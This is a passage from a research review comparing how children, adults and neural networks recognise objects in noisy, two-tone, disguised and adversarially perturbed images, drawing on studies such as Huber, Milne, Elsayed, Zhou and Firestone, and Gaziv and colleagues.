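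This fits the prediction that stickers would not mislead a child who knows the stop sign. It also suggests that a red sign with a different outline would be more likely to mislead the child, but that inference is shaky because the experiment set shape against texture, whereas the altered sign would set shape against colour, which seemed to matter to the three-year-olds in the logo experiments. A cat also differs from an elephant in many more ways than an octagon differs from a circle.

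Two observers can be equally accurate but fail on different pictures, so Huber and colleagues also measured error consistency. This compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often they would agree given their accuracy alone. If two people each get 80% of the pictures right, independently of each other, they will both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, that is 12 points above chance out of a possible 32, which gives a score, called kappa, of about 0.38.

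On distorted pictures, agreement between people from different age groups averaged a kappa of 0.361, compared with 0.127 between people and networks. Children and adults thus tend to misidentify the same pictures, while the networks mostly fail on different ones. This pattern is better evidence than any accuracy score that human and machine vision differ in kind, though it concerns only random distortions.

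### How the networks compare

The five networks date from 2014 to 2022, and none is a vision-language model. The two trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled photographs, were usually far less accurate than humans on distorted pictures. The other three, trained on 14 million, 940 million and 3.6 billion images, sometimes did better than people. So even in 2023, not all machines coped worse with noise than children did.

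Children seem to need less visual input than neural networks to become robust to distorted images. Huber and colleagues estimated how much a child has seen by counting fixations, about 2.56 per second at ages 4 to 6. A five-year-old who has been awake 12 hours a day has had about 79 million waking seconds, or roughly 200 million fixations. Most fixations show nearly the same scene as the one before. If only one image a minute counts as new, the total falls to 1.3 million, about the size of ImageNet. This range is too wide for an exact ratio to mean much. But even with every fixation counted for a 13- to 15-year-old, the largest network had about ten times as much input and was only about as robust.

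Preschool children also do well on sparser pictures. Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024), in *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, tested 128 children aged three to five with complete, distorted and incomplete outlines of objects. Each outline appeared for 100 to 300 milliseconds, with other patterns immediately before and after it, and the child chose between two answers. Four- and five-year-olds beat chance with every type of outline at every duration. Three-year-olds did so with complete outlines, but they beat chance only at 200 milliseconds with distorted ones and only at 250 with incomplete ones.

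Scoring above chance is a low bar when guessing gives 50%, and the three-year-olds' patchy results probably reflect small groups as much as any real effect of speed. But the children did well compared with the networks, which matched the youngest children at the fastest speeds or on the hardest outlines and rarely matched the older ones. Networks generally did better if they had feedback connections, which send information back to earlier layers, or were trained on more varied images.

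A fuller version of the study appeared in *Science Advances* in July 2025. Temple University (2025) announced that preschoolers had outperformed the best vision models available, but added that some models did better, namely those with more visual experience than any person could have. The networks in the 2024 version used designs from 2020 and 2022, so the result is a poor guide to the systems of 2026. Vlad Ayzenberg, the lead researcher, says in the announcement that AI models "make mistakes that no human would", but a two-choice test of accuracy can't establish that. The error-consistency scores from Bern support the weaker claim that people and networks tend to fail on different pictures.

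### When the edges disappear

The results so far suggest that object recognition is nearly mature by five. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* (Milne, Lisi and colleagues, 2024) reports a very different result for two-tone images, which are made by blurring a photograph and then turning every pixel black or white. Shadows and objects run together, and many viewers see only blotches. But once adults have seen the original photograph, they see a face or a panda in the blotches and find it hard not to.

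The researchers showed 20 such images to 72 children aged 4 to 12 and to 13 adults. Each participant tried to name the two-tone image and then saw it change into the grey photograph, which they also named. The photograph then faded back into the two-tone version, and the participant had to touch two parts of the object, such as the panda's nose and left eye.

When they first saw the two-tone images, 4- to 5-year-olds named 26% of them and adults named 63%. Children of every age named the grey photographs about as well as adults did, so ignorance of the objects can't explain this gap, and normalising by the photograph scores would make almost no difference. The two-tone alteration impaired the children's recognition more than the adults'.

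Seeing the original photograph also helped the youngest children less than it helped adults. Afterwards, adults located the parts equally well whether or not they had recognised the two-tone image at first. The youngest children still did much worse on the images they had failed to recognise, even moments after seeing the photograph. By age 10 to 12, children performed like adults.

The young children's mistakes followed a pattern. When asked to find a cowboy's hat, many of the 4- to 5-year-olds touched a hat-shaped blotch elsewhere in the picture. When shown a woman's face, many picked out the features of a smaller face that the blotches happened to form on her forehead. Adults never made this kind of error on the images with such decoys. The young children were looking for a part with the right outline and paying too little attention to where it belonged. A child could make the same kind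 of mistake with a sticker that happens to look like a face, at least when the rest of the sign is hard to make out.

Studies of older children have found similar results. Huber and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Bova and colleagues, who gave clinical vision tests to children aged 6 to 11. Simple skills such as telling shapes apart were already mature at six, but the children kept improving at recognising objects presented in hard-to-decode ways. In *Developmental trajectories of part-based and configural object recognition in adolescence*, Jüttner, Wakui and colleagues tested 312 pupils aged 7 to 16 and 80 adults, and found that sensitivity to how an object's parts fit together also matures late.

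The main experiments set children rather different problems:

| Study | Ages of children | Alteration | How the child answered | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues | 4–15 | Noisy pixels or smearing | Pointed to one of 16 icons | 6.25% |
| Ayzenberg and Lourenco | 3–5 | Outlines distorted or partly missing | Chose between two objects | 50% |
| Milne and colleagues | 4–12 | Blurred, then reduced to black and white | Named the object, then touched its parts | Close to 0% for naming |

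A list of answers makes recognition easier, since the child only has to decide which option fits best. That could account for some of the difference in scores between the studies. But the adults who saw two-tone images also had to name them without a list, so the lack of a list doesn't obviously explain why the children scored so much lower.

The type of damage explains the findings better. Pixel noise leaves most of the true outline in place, and a viewer can recover it by averaging over neighbouring pixels. In a two-tone image, some edges have vanished and others belong to shadows. The viewer has to work out which edges go together, which is much easier when they know what the picture shows. The findings are compatible if "robustness" covers several abilities that mature at different ages.

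Milne and colleagues say they can't tell why the change comes so late. Children may lack the brain connections needed to use knowledge to interpret what they see, or their memory of the photograph may be tied too closely to that one view of it. Experience with pictures may matter too. The researchers cite a study in which adults from an isolated tribe, who had seen very few pictures, also got less help from the original photograph than Western adults did.

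They also tested three networks from the 2010s. The best, NASNet-Large, recognised about as many two-tone images as the 4- to 5-year-olds, and its confidence in the right answer correlated strongly with the children's success across images (r = 0.84). This seems to clash with the low error consistency found in Bern, but the correlation included four easy images, made without blurring, that nearly everyone recognised, and a few very easy items can raise a correlation. Kappa is also a stricter test of whether two observers see alike, because it removes the agreement that comes from overall accuracy.

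The stickered stop sign of 2017 is more like the noisy photographs than the two-tone images, because its outline and colours are still visible. A sign half in hard shadow would be more like the two-tone images, and a young child might well be worse than an adult at recognising it, with or without stickers.

### Hats and glasses on strangers

Some experiments with faces are more like the sticker case, because the researchers added something visible without changing the face itself. Diamond and Carey (1977), in *Developmental Changes in the Representation of Faces*, showed children aged 6 to 16 a photograph of a stranger and asked which of two other photographs showed the same person. Accuracy rose sharply between ages 6 and 10 and changed little after that. Certain disguises with items such as hats and glasses especially misled the six- and eight-year-olds.

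The disguises also misled children who could see all the photographs at once, so forgetting was not the cause. Carey (1992), in *Becoming a face expert*, reviews several such tasks, in which children judge whether two photographs show the same person. Young children did very badly when the hairstyle, clothing, lighting, expression or angle of view differed. Carey concludes that they have trouble encoding a new face, which means forming a description of it that still holds when the picture changes. This weakness is surprising at their age because, as Carey and Diamond (1994) point out, even infants have an impressive capacity to encode faces.

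The children are unlikely to have misunderstood "the same person" to mean "the person in the same hat". Diamond and Carey found that when six-year-olds already knew the people in the photographs, they made few errors, and the disguises had no effect on them. They evidently understood that a person stays the same in a different hat. They applied the same rule to strangers but saw wrongly, or at least saw too little, because they could not pick out what the two photographs had in common.

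Researchers disagree about what young children miss in a disguised face. In *From Piecemeal to Configurational Representation of Faces* (1977), Carey and Diamond reported that children under about ten remember upside-down photographs of faces almost as well as upright ones, unlike older children and adults. They argued that young children recognize faces by separate features, such as a striking nose, and only later by the arrangement of the whole face. On this account, young children treat a hat as another striking feature.

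*Unfamiliar Face Recognition Process in 6-year Old Children* (Oyama, 2007) discusses a later criticism of the disguise experiments, that clothing draws attention away from the whole inside of the face, including both the separate features and their arrangement. A child might therefore be able to take in the arrangement but fail the test because she was looking at the hat. If so, the experiments show where children direct their attention but provide little evidence about how they process what they attend to.

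Either way, the difference between strangers and familiar people matters for the stop sign. A child who knows the sign well is like the six-year-old looking at somebody she knows, and stickers should not mislead her. One who has seen it only once or twice is more like a child looking at a stranger, and might mistake a bold sticker for part of the sign. The comparison is loose, since telling one face from another is harder than telling a stop sign from a speed-limit sign, but it suggests that how well a child knows the sign could matter more than her age.

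### The cat in the dog mask and the painted raccoon

In two well-known experiments, children changed their minds about what an animal was after seeing or hearing about a change to its appearance. In a study published in 1969, Rheta De Vries let children aged three to six meet a tame cat. An experimenter then hid the cat's head behind a screen and put a realistic dog mask on it, leaving its back half in view. Many of the three-year-olds said that the animal was now a dog, while most of the six-year-olds said that it was still a cat.

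In his 1989 book *Concepts, Kinds, and Cognitive Development*, Frank Keil described using stories and pictures to test how children classify disguised animals. In one story, doctors dyed a raccoon black, painted a white stripe down its back and gave it a sac of smelly liquid, so that it looked and smelled like a skunk. Keil then asked children which animal it was. Kindergartners, aged about five, mostly said it had become a skunk, while fourth graders, aged nine or ten, mostly said it was still a raccoon.

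Keil's children all saw the picture correctly. It showed something that looked like a skunk, and they knew from the story how it had come to look that way. They disagreed about what makes an animal a skunk. The younger ones went by its present appearance, and the older ones by its origins or its insides. An adult could judge other things by their present form, as the younger children did, and rightly call a church converted into flats a block of flats.

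The children's answers about the cat are harder to interpret. The three-year-olds had stroked it and could still see its tail, so they had good reason to know it was the same animal. They may have believed that it had changed into a dog, which would be a mistake about what can happen to animals. Or they may have taken "What is it now?" as a question about what it looked like, and answered that correctly. The question can't distinguish between these possibilities. Asking the child what is under the mask, or seeing whether she offers the animal cat food, would be more informative.

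Keil found that young children treat costumes and surgery differently. When an animal in a story was only dressed up as another, even the younger children tended to say that it remained what it was. A sticker on a stop sign is more like a costume than surgery, so by the same rule the sign is still a stop sign. The masked cat shows that a vivid disguise can still sway a three-year-old, but that mask covered the animal's whole face with a convincing picture of something else. The equivalent for a road sign would be a full cover printed as a speed-limit sign, which most adults would get wrong too.

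Children may also respond differently to a change depending on whether it is gradual. *Children require more evidence to revise beliefs under gradual perceptual change* reports experiments in which a series of pictures turned one object into another. When the change was gradual, children aged five and six named the second object at about the tenth picture on average, compared with between the eighth and the ninth in a random series. If vandals added stickers one by one to a stop sign that a child passes every day, this slowness to change her answer would probably help her to go on calling it a stop sign.

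### Alterations that nobody fitted to a child

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the alterations by hand or left them to chance. The noise in the Bern study was random, and the researchers kept only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier work, which made the test easier for human viewers. Milne and her colleagues came closest to searching for difficult images. They tried 41 images on 13 adults and 16 children, then kept 20 that were hard to recognise at first but easy after seeing the original. But picking from 41 candidates is a much weaker search than using a program that adjusts thousands of pixel values, guided by a network's score.

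Resistance to random changes is also weak evidence of resistance to fitted ones, as the toy classifier showed. A child's visual system might have weaknesses that noise, hats and dog masks would almost never expose. To look for them, researchers would have to compute a perturbation from children's answers, or from a network that predicts those answers well, and compare it with a control perturbation. Using the answers alone would require a great many of them, and each participant in Bern gave only about 150.

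## How do adults respond to images altered to mislead ordinary networks?

Perturbations made to mislead ordinary networks also sway adults slightly. When people see a picture for about a fifteenth of a second, the perturbation causes between 4 and 9 more mistakes per 100 pictures than a control perturbation does. When they can look for as long as they like, they usually name the object correctly, but the perturbation still slightly affects which of two nearly identical pictures they think looks more like a cat.

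These experiments mostly test transfer from networks to people. Nobody adjusted the images based on people's answers, so the results can't show how badly a perturbation designed for people would mislead them. They also don't show how perturbations from robustly trained networks would affect people, which the next section discusses.

### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues computed each perturbation on ten networks at once and, for the main test, kept it only if it fooled all ten. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at, so the researchers also put a simple model of the retina in front of each network to blur each picture increasingly towards its edges. A perturbation that relied on fine detail in the corners would then fail against the networks too, so the blur steered the search towards changes that a human eye could pick up.

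The photographs showed cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages. The perturbation changed each pixel value by up to 32 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, enough for a person to see on a screen. Thirty-eight adults took part. Each sat 61 centimetres from the screen in a dim room, looked at a cross, and then saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed at once by ten high-contrast random patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". This masked presentation was deliberately so short that people made mistakes even on clean pictures, because a weak influence can't show up in the scores of people who get everything right.

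The table shows how many participants did worse with the adversarial perturbation than with a clean picture or the control, an upside-down copy.

| Photographs | Participants | Worse than with clean pictures | Worse than with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbages | 32 | 21 | 23 |

Many people took part in more than one group, so the table has 91 comparisons with the control. In 61 of them, the person did worse with the adversarial perturbation. We would expect about 45 if it made no difference whether the perturbation matched the picture. The difference in accuracy was clear for the pets and the vegetables (p < 0.001) but borderline for the spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

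The best estimate of the effect's size comes from a later analysis of the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). It found that errors increased over the control by an average of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The same perturbations usually fooled even the two networks that were not used to compute them.

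The perturbation might have caused more errors only by making a cat harder to see, rather than by making it look like a dog. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues added a condition in which neither answer was right. A participant might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" with a slightly larger budget of 40, and have to choose "cat" or "dog". If the perturbation only damaged the picture, people would choose the targeted animal half the time. In all three groups they chose it more often, and the effect was largest for spiders and snakes. The effect was reliable among quick answers but not slow ones.

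This forced choice is the study's best evidence that people can pick up some trace of the target class in the perturbation. It is weaker evidence about what they saw, because someone who presses "dog" for an aeroplane may have noticed something faintly dog-like, or may have had no idea and followed a hunch.

### Guessing what the machine answered

A year later, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people a different task in the psychology study *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. They ran eight experiments online, seven with 200 people and one with 400. Each picture stayed on the screen until the participant answered.

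Four of the experiments used 48 "fooling images", computer-generated patterns that depict nothing in particular but that a network labels confidently. One was a golden blob that the network labeled a bagel. Another experiment used eight pictures resembling television static. The rest used altered versions of real things: handwritten digits with some pixels changed, photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of solid objects with altered surfaces, such as an orange that a network classified as a power drill. The photographs and the solid objects are the most like a sign with stickers on it.

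In Zhou and Firestone's experiments, people who had to choose between the machine's label and a random one for a fooling image picked the machine's label 74% of the time. They could also tell the machine's first-choice label from its second, such as "bagel" from "pretzel", though less reliably. For most of the experiments, Zhou and Firestone also reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which ranged from 81% to 98%.

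In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected that such figures make the agreement look stronger than it was. They used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed with the machine. The table shows both measures.

| Pictures | Answers offered | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected from guessing |
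|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images | All 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Television static | Eight pictures to match to a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
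| Photographs with noise in a corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Solid objects with an altered surface | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels to choose from, a person who guesses will match the machine on one picture out of 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everybody who matched it on two or more pictures as agreeing with the machine, plus half of those who matched it exactly once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that this rule would count about 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing. The real participants did much better, but they still matched the machine on only about five of the 48 pictures, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments matched it on half of them.

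Both measures are legitimate, since the share of people above chance shows that the agreement is real and widespread, and the average shows that it is mostly slight. Agreement also varied widely between images. One fooling image that the network called a chain-link fence does look like one, but on 21 of the 48 images, people agreed with the network no more often than guessing would predict.

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using rough cues such as colour and curvature to rule out unlikely answers. One of the pictures contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. A person choosing between "volcano" and three random labels can pick "volcano" just because it is the only orange thing on the list. To test this, the researchers took ten of the pictures and gave one group wrong answers that shared such features. For the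 orange curve, these were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. This group agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A second group, given random wrong answers, agreed 49.8% of the time.

The choice of pictures mattered just as much. When several fooling images existed for the same label, the researchers asked 100 people which looked most like the object and which looked least like it. New participants agreed with the machine's labels well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar, although the machine was equally confident about both. People matched pictures the researchers had made to resemble television static to the machine's labels no better than chance, and no picture did reliably better than the rest.

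The study's last experiment used 20 pictures that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. If a picture fools many networks because it contains features of the target object, people should be able to see those features too. When the other answer options were random labels, people again agreed with the networks well above chance. When the other options fitted the picture, agreement fell slightly below chance. Any two networks gave the same label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person did so only about 10% of the time. This is strong evidence that a picture can fool many networks without looking right to people.

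Still, the comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers chose the competing answers by eye to suit the picture, which partly built low agreement into the design. The result shows that "volcano" isn't the best description of the orange curve, but the curve may still look somewhat like a volcano. The network's 99% confidence also doesn't mean that it detected an overwhelming resemblance. Classifiers usually turn raw scores into confidences with a function called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. With only two labels, scores of 10 and 5 become confidences of 99.3% and 0.7%. Zhou and Firestone point out that treating their participants' votes the same way could also produce high "confidence".

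Even if participants had always agreed with the machine, that would not have meant that the images misled them. In the task with altered digits, a participant might see a 4 with some odd marks on it, but 4 was not among the answers. She had to work out which other digit the machine had classified it as, and she could correctly answer 7 while still knowing that it was a 4. Similarly, a driver could guess that a computer would classify a stop sign with stickers as a speed limit sign, and still stop.

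The "What is this?" experiment comes closer to testing what people themselves saw, but the fooling images show no real object that people could mistake for something else, and participants could not answer "a pattern". Zhou and Firestone doubt that people truly recognised most of the pictures. They distinguish looking like a thing from appearing to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone believing there is a dog in the sky. A classifier cannot express this distinction because it must choose from a fixed list of labels.

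They also doubt that people could guess the machine's answer when a perturbation consists of tiny changes all over a photograph. They suggest that the reason may be the limits of eyesight rather than the way people recognise objects, a possibility discussed in a later section.

### Which picture looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues, who included most of the 2018 researchers, tested whether such faint perturbations affect people at all. They had three concerns about the earlier experiment. It gave people only two buttons, so someone who saw a third animal, or just an unclear dog, could not report it. Its budget of 32 was larger than is usual in attacks on networks. And a perturbation that strong might hide the parts of the picture that people need to tell the two classes apart. The upside-down copy would not control for this, because it would fall on other parts.

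To test this last worry, they repeated the cat-and-dog test with 50 people and no time limit. Participants got 13.5% wrong with the adversarial perturbation and 8.9% with the control. The researchers accept that hiding parts of the picture may therefore explain some of the original effect. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because covering part of an aeroplane gives people no reason to choose "dog" over "cat". With perturbations of this size, unlimited time greatly reduces people's errors but does not quite remove the difference between the perturbation and its control, so the usual summary of the 2018 study, that the pictures fool only people in a hurry, needs qualifying.

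Their main experiments used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Two versions of one photograph stayed on the screen side by side until the participant chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. About 390 people recruited online took part in each of the three experiments. The table describes the experiments using "cat" as the example, and its last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the average over all four budgets.

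| What the photograph showed | First version | Second version | Choices in line with the networks, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | Perturbed towards "cat" | Perturbed away from "cat" | 53 to 55 |
| Something else | Perturbed towards "cat" | Same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 55 to 57 |
| Something else | Perturbed towards "cat" | Perturbed towards "truck" | 55 to 57 |

The bias grew with the perturbation budget but was still present at a budget of 2. At that budget, in experiments like the cat-or-truck one, people made the choice that the networks predicted 52 times out of 100, compared with 50 for guessing. A network that had not contributed to the perturbations made that choice 85.3 times out of 100.

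These figures are easy to misread, because half the choices would match the networks' by chance even if the perturbation did nothing. Suppose that the perturbation determines a share s of the choices and that people guess on the rest. The share that matches the networks is then s + (1 − s)/2. If this equals 0.52, s is 0.04, so the perturbation determines about 4 choices in 100. For the network, the same calculation gives about 71 in 100. This is surely a simplification, since a perturbation may push some people away from the networks' choice, but it gives an idea of the gap.

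Such a small bias is detectable only because so many people took part. Each of the 389 participants made 96 choices that counted. If the trials were evenly divided among the budgets, each person made 24 choices at a budget of 2, for a total of about 9,300. Chance alone would typically move the average of that many choices by half a percentage point, and the bias is four times as large. For one person making 24 choices, chance typically moves the result by about 10 points, so nobody could discover the effect just by looking at a few of the pictures.

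The question "Which looks more like a cat?" measures sensitivity, meaning whether the perturbation makes any difference to a person's judgment, rather than misrecognition. Both pictures might show an omelette, and a participant who picks the one on the left has found it very slightly more cat-like than the other but hasn't mistaken it for a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, participants made relatively few mistakes, even at a budget of 16.

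Each of the three experiments has a weakness that another addresses. In the first, a perturbation could make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. The mirrored control in the second rules out the size of the change as an explanation, but the fitted perturbation looked more distorted than its mirror image. People might therefore have based their choices on distortion, although a further test suggested that they did not. The third experiment is the most convincing on this point, because people chose differently from the same pair of pictures depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks, which sharpness or distortion alone could not explain. However, the question is rather absurd when neither picture shows a cat or a truck, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

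Pictures that biased people more also tended to bias networks more, but the relationship was weak. Across individual pictures, the correlation between the bias in people and the bias in a network not used to make the perturbations ranged from 0.13 to 0.29, depending on the experiment.

In another experiment, people compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the picture, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate distant parts of it. They more often picked the self-attention version as closer to the target class. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people's preference was weakly correlated with the difference in edges (0.16). So even faint perturbations seem to influence people partly through the outlines they add or alter.

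### Noticing a change and being misled by it

People can notice a change without being misled by it, as when a driver sees stickers on a stop sign and still stops. They can also, at least in principle, be swayed by a change they haven't noticed, so a perturbation described as "invisible to humans" may still affect them.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked only whether somebody had altered each picture. Each participant judged ten photographs in five versions: the original and versions altered with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the maximum norm. People mostly missed the smallest changes, but they recognised most of the altered pictures at a budget of 4 and over 80% at a budget of 8.

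The ordinary networks in the same study failed at budgets far smaller than those at which people began to notice anything. ResNet50, for example, named the species correctly in about 74% of the original test photographs, but its accuracy fell to 0.15% at a budget of 1.

These detection rates are probably higher than they would be in daily life, because the participants had seen examples of altered pictures, knew to look for changes, and saw the same bird several times. The survey also didn't ask them to name the bird, so it can't show whether the alterations misled anybody. Naming the species would be a poor test anyway, since many people can't do it even with an unaltered photograph.

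Together, the two studies do not show that perturbations with a budget of 2 influence people without their knowledge. People usually missed changes of that size in the survey, and changes of that size shifted people's choices in the paired comparisons. But the studies used different pictures and networks, and two versions side by side are easier to compare than single pictures shown one after another. The bias at a budget of 2 is also so small that a few people who noticed something could account for it. To settle the question, researchers would have to show the same people the same pictures and ask both which one looks more like a cat and whether they can see any difference.

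The separation is clearer at larger budgets. Most people in the survey could tell that a picture had changed at a budget of 8, and people in the other study still classified pictures well at 16. They saw the change and dismissed it, as adults presumably do with stickers on a sign.

### Pictures behind geometric masks

A visible pattern laid over a picture resembles a sticker more than a faint perturbation does. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared people and networks on photographs covered with a semi-transparent geometric mask. The mask had an opacity of 64, 96 or 128, on a scale where 255 would hide the picture completely, and some photographs had no mask. Six people each classified 25 photographs at every level, with no time limit, choosing from ten very different classes. The researchers limited five networks to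 the same ten classes.

Without the mask, people and networks were nearly perfect. With it, people did better than all five networks at every opacity, and their accuracy stayed above 93%. An ordinary ResNet50 performed poorly even at an opacity of 64. At 128, where the mask is about half opaque, the best networks got about 13% of the pictures wrong.

Six people giving 25 answers each make 150 answers per level, so the human scores could easily be off by a few percentage points. The networks also classified all the photographs, while the people saw only a small random sample. The direction of the result is believable, especially given how badly some networks did, but the exact gap between people and the best network is uncertain.

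The mask was also adversarial in a different sense from the other perturbations, because the researchers used one fixed pattern for all the photographs instead of computing a new one for each. They chose it because it had been among the most effective against some of the networks they had tested. This gave the people an advantage, since nobody had searched for the mask that people find hardest.

Some of the networks' weakness came from unfamiliarity with masks. The researchers trained a standard ResNet50 further on a set of photographs, half of them overlaid with a different mask from the same family, and it then came close to the human scores. So did DINOv2-B, a network trained on 142 million unlabelled images with no special practice on masks. In wider tests, this kind of extra training helped with masks of new shapes and sizes but not with masks in unfamiliar colours.

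## Can a small change make most adults see a different object?

A small change can make most adults see a different object if a robust-trained network guides the change and "small" includes a typical shift of about 20 grey levels out of 255. In a 2023 experiment, people shown such pictures named something other than the original category in about 90% of their answers. When the researchers picked a new category in advance, people named it about 60% of the time. Nobody has shown a comparable effect with changes of 2 or 3 grey levels, which are enough to fool an ordinary network.

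The meaning of the result is less clear. If most viewers call an altered photograph of a dog a crab, they may have made a mistake, or the picture may now really look like a crab. Which of these is true affects whether people count as vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

### Nine buttons and a fifth of a second

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, had reason to doubt that human perception is as stable as most researchers assumed. Networks trained to be robust resist tiny perturbations, but slightly larger ones still change how they classify an image. These networks' internal responses also match recordings from the primate visual system better than those of ordinary networks do. If such a network is a good model of human vision, the perturbations that still fool it should also fool people.

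The researchers computed their perturbations on four versions of ResNet50, one ordinary and three robust-trained with Euclidean budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each perturbation, a program calculates which way to move each pixel value to worsen the network's answer, moves all the values slightly in that direction, and shrinks the total change if it exceeds the budget. It repeats these steps up to 2,000 times. The researchers made both untargeted and targeted perturbations. In the targeted version, one photograph of a dog yields eight test pictures, one for each of the other categories.

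The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture in the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds. They then chose from nine buttons (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect), with no time limit. No masking pattern followed the picture, so people had a much better view than in 2018, when they saw pictures for about 70 milliseconds, followed by a mask.

Some participants on a site like this press buttons without looking. To correct for it, Gaziv and colleagues mixed in pictures of a blue circle or triangle, which anyone paying attention would name correctly, and used the errors to estimate each person's share of random answers, γ. If p′ is the observed rate of some answer, the corrected rate is

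p = (p′ − γ/9) ÷ (1 − γ).

If someone answers at random on 10% of trials and names the target on 55% of all trials, the corrected rate is (0.55 − 0.011) ÷ 0.9, or about 60%. The correction made little difference overall because the average share of random answers was 4.9%.

The table shows what people answered when the change had a Euclidean norm of 30. A dash means the measure does not apply or the researchers give no figure.

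| Change to the picture | Answers outside the original category | Answers naming the chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | – |
| Random noise | 13.4% | – |
| Computed on the ordinary network | Only slightly raised | No targeted effect |
| Blended with a photograph of the target | – | No targeted effect |
| Computed on the network robust-trained with a budget of 3 | About 90% | About 60% |

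People gave a wrong answer to 11.6% of the clean pictures. If those errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong categories, each would be chosen about 1.5% of the time. The targeted perturbation therefore raised the rate for the target category from perhaps 1 or 2% to 60%. The 11% rate expected from guessing among nine buttons is too high a baseline, because people who can see that a picture shows a dog don't guess.

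The effect also started well below the full budget. With the best guide, more than 10% of answers named the target once the perturbation's norm reached about 9.

The blended pictures are a useful control. Two photographs in this collection are typically about 130 apart in the same norm, so a change of 30 moves a picture of a dog about 23% of the way towards a picture of a crab. People shown such a blend still saw the dog. A change of the same size made using the robust-trained network led most people to answer "crab", so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

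Gaziv and colleagues call these changes "wormholes" because they are short paths between pictures with very different meanings. The changes also worked on pictures from outside the networks' training collection. People named the target 51% of the time when these pictures came from the same nine categories, and 55% of the time when they were arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media. Starting from pure noise gave 70%, though the resulting pictures often looked unconvincing. The method also worked for new targets such as koalas and octopuses, but less well on average.

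More viewing time did not help people much. The supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, reports a test with viewing times from well under 100 milliseconds to 800. The disruption was largely stable from 100 milliseconds up. The test used a budget of 20, so it doesn't directly show what extra time would do at 30, and even 800 milliseconds is far less time than a person has with a photograph in the hand. Still, short viewing time does not appear to explain this effect, although it partly explained the one in 2018.

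The experiment's analysis included images that as few as two people had classified, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one picture. People also had only nine buttons to choose from, so they could not answer "a dog with something odd on its face" or "half dog, half crab". People were still harder to mislead than the networks. It typically took about twice as large a perturbation to mislead them as it took to mislead a second robustly trained network that had not guided the search.

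### How large is a norm of 30?

The pictures measured 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values in total, and the researchers scaled each value from 0 to 1. If every value changes by the same amount c, the Euclidean norm of the change is c × √150,528, or about 388c. A norm of 30 therefore means that c is about 0.077, or about 20 grey levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

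| Euclidean norm | What it describes | Typical change, 0 to 1 | Typical change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Budget used to train the best guide | 0.008 | 2 |
| 9 | Over 10% of answers name the target | 0.023 | 6 |
| 20 | Test of viewing times | 0.052 | 13 |
| 30 | Main results | 0.077 | 20 |
| 130 | Typical distance between two photographs | 0.34 | 85 |
| 388 | Black picture changed to white | 1 | 255 |

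The typical change is a root mean square, so some values change more and others less. If the program put the whole budget into a quarter of the values, those would change by about 39 grey levels and the rest not at all. Changing the corners of a picture does little to turn a dog into a crab. *L-WISE* (2024) supports this with a related method that strengthens the signs of a picture's true category to help people learn categories. Its changes fell mostly on the main subject, in the middle of the picture.

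A norm of 30 is small compared with the distance between two photographs. Gaziv and colleagues chose it because random noise of that size hardly affected people's answers, and the usual assumption was that no other change of that size would either. But it is large for an attack on a network. It is ten times the budget used to train the best guide, and most people in the bird survey described earlier noticed changes of 8 grey levels, so they would surely notice 20.

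But the result isn't trivial just because people can see the change. Nearly everybody still recognizes a dog in a photograph with 20 grey levels of visible noise added. A line 20 levels darker than its surroundings is also easy to see, so a program allowed to make changes of this size can draw faint outlines and shade in new parts. These changes are small compared with the difference between two ordinary pictures, but they are not imperceptible.

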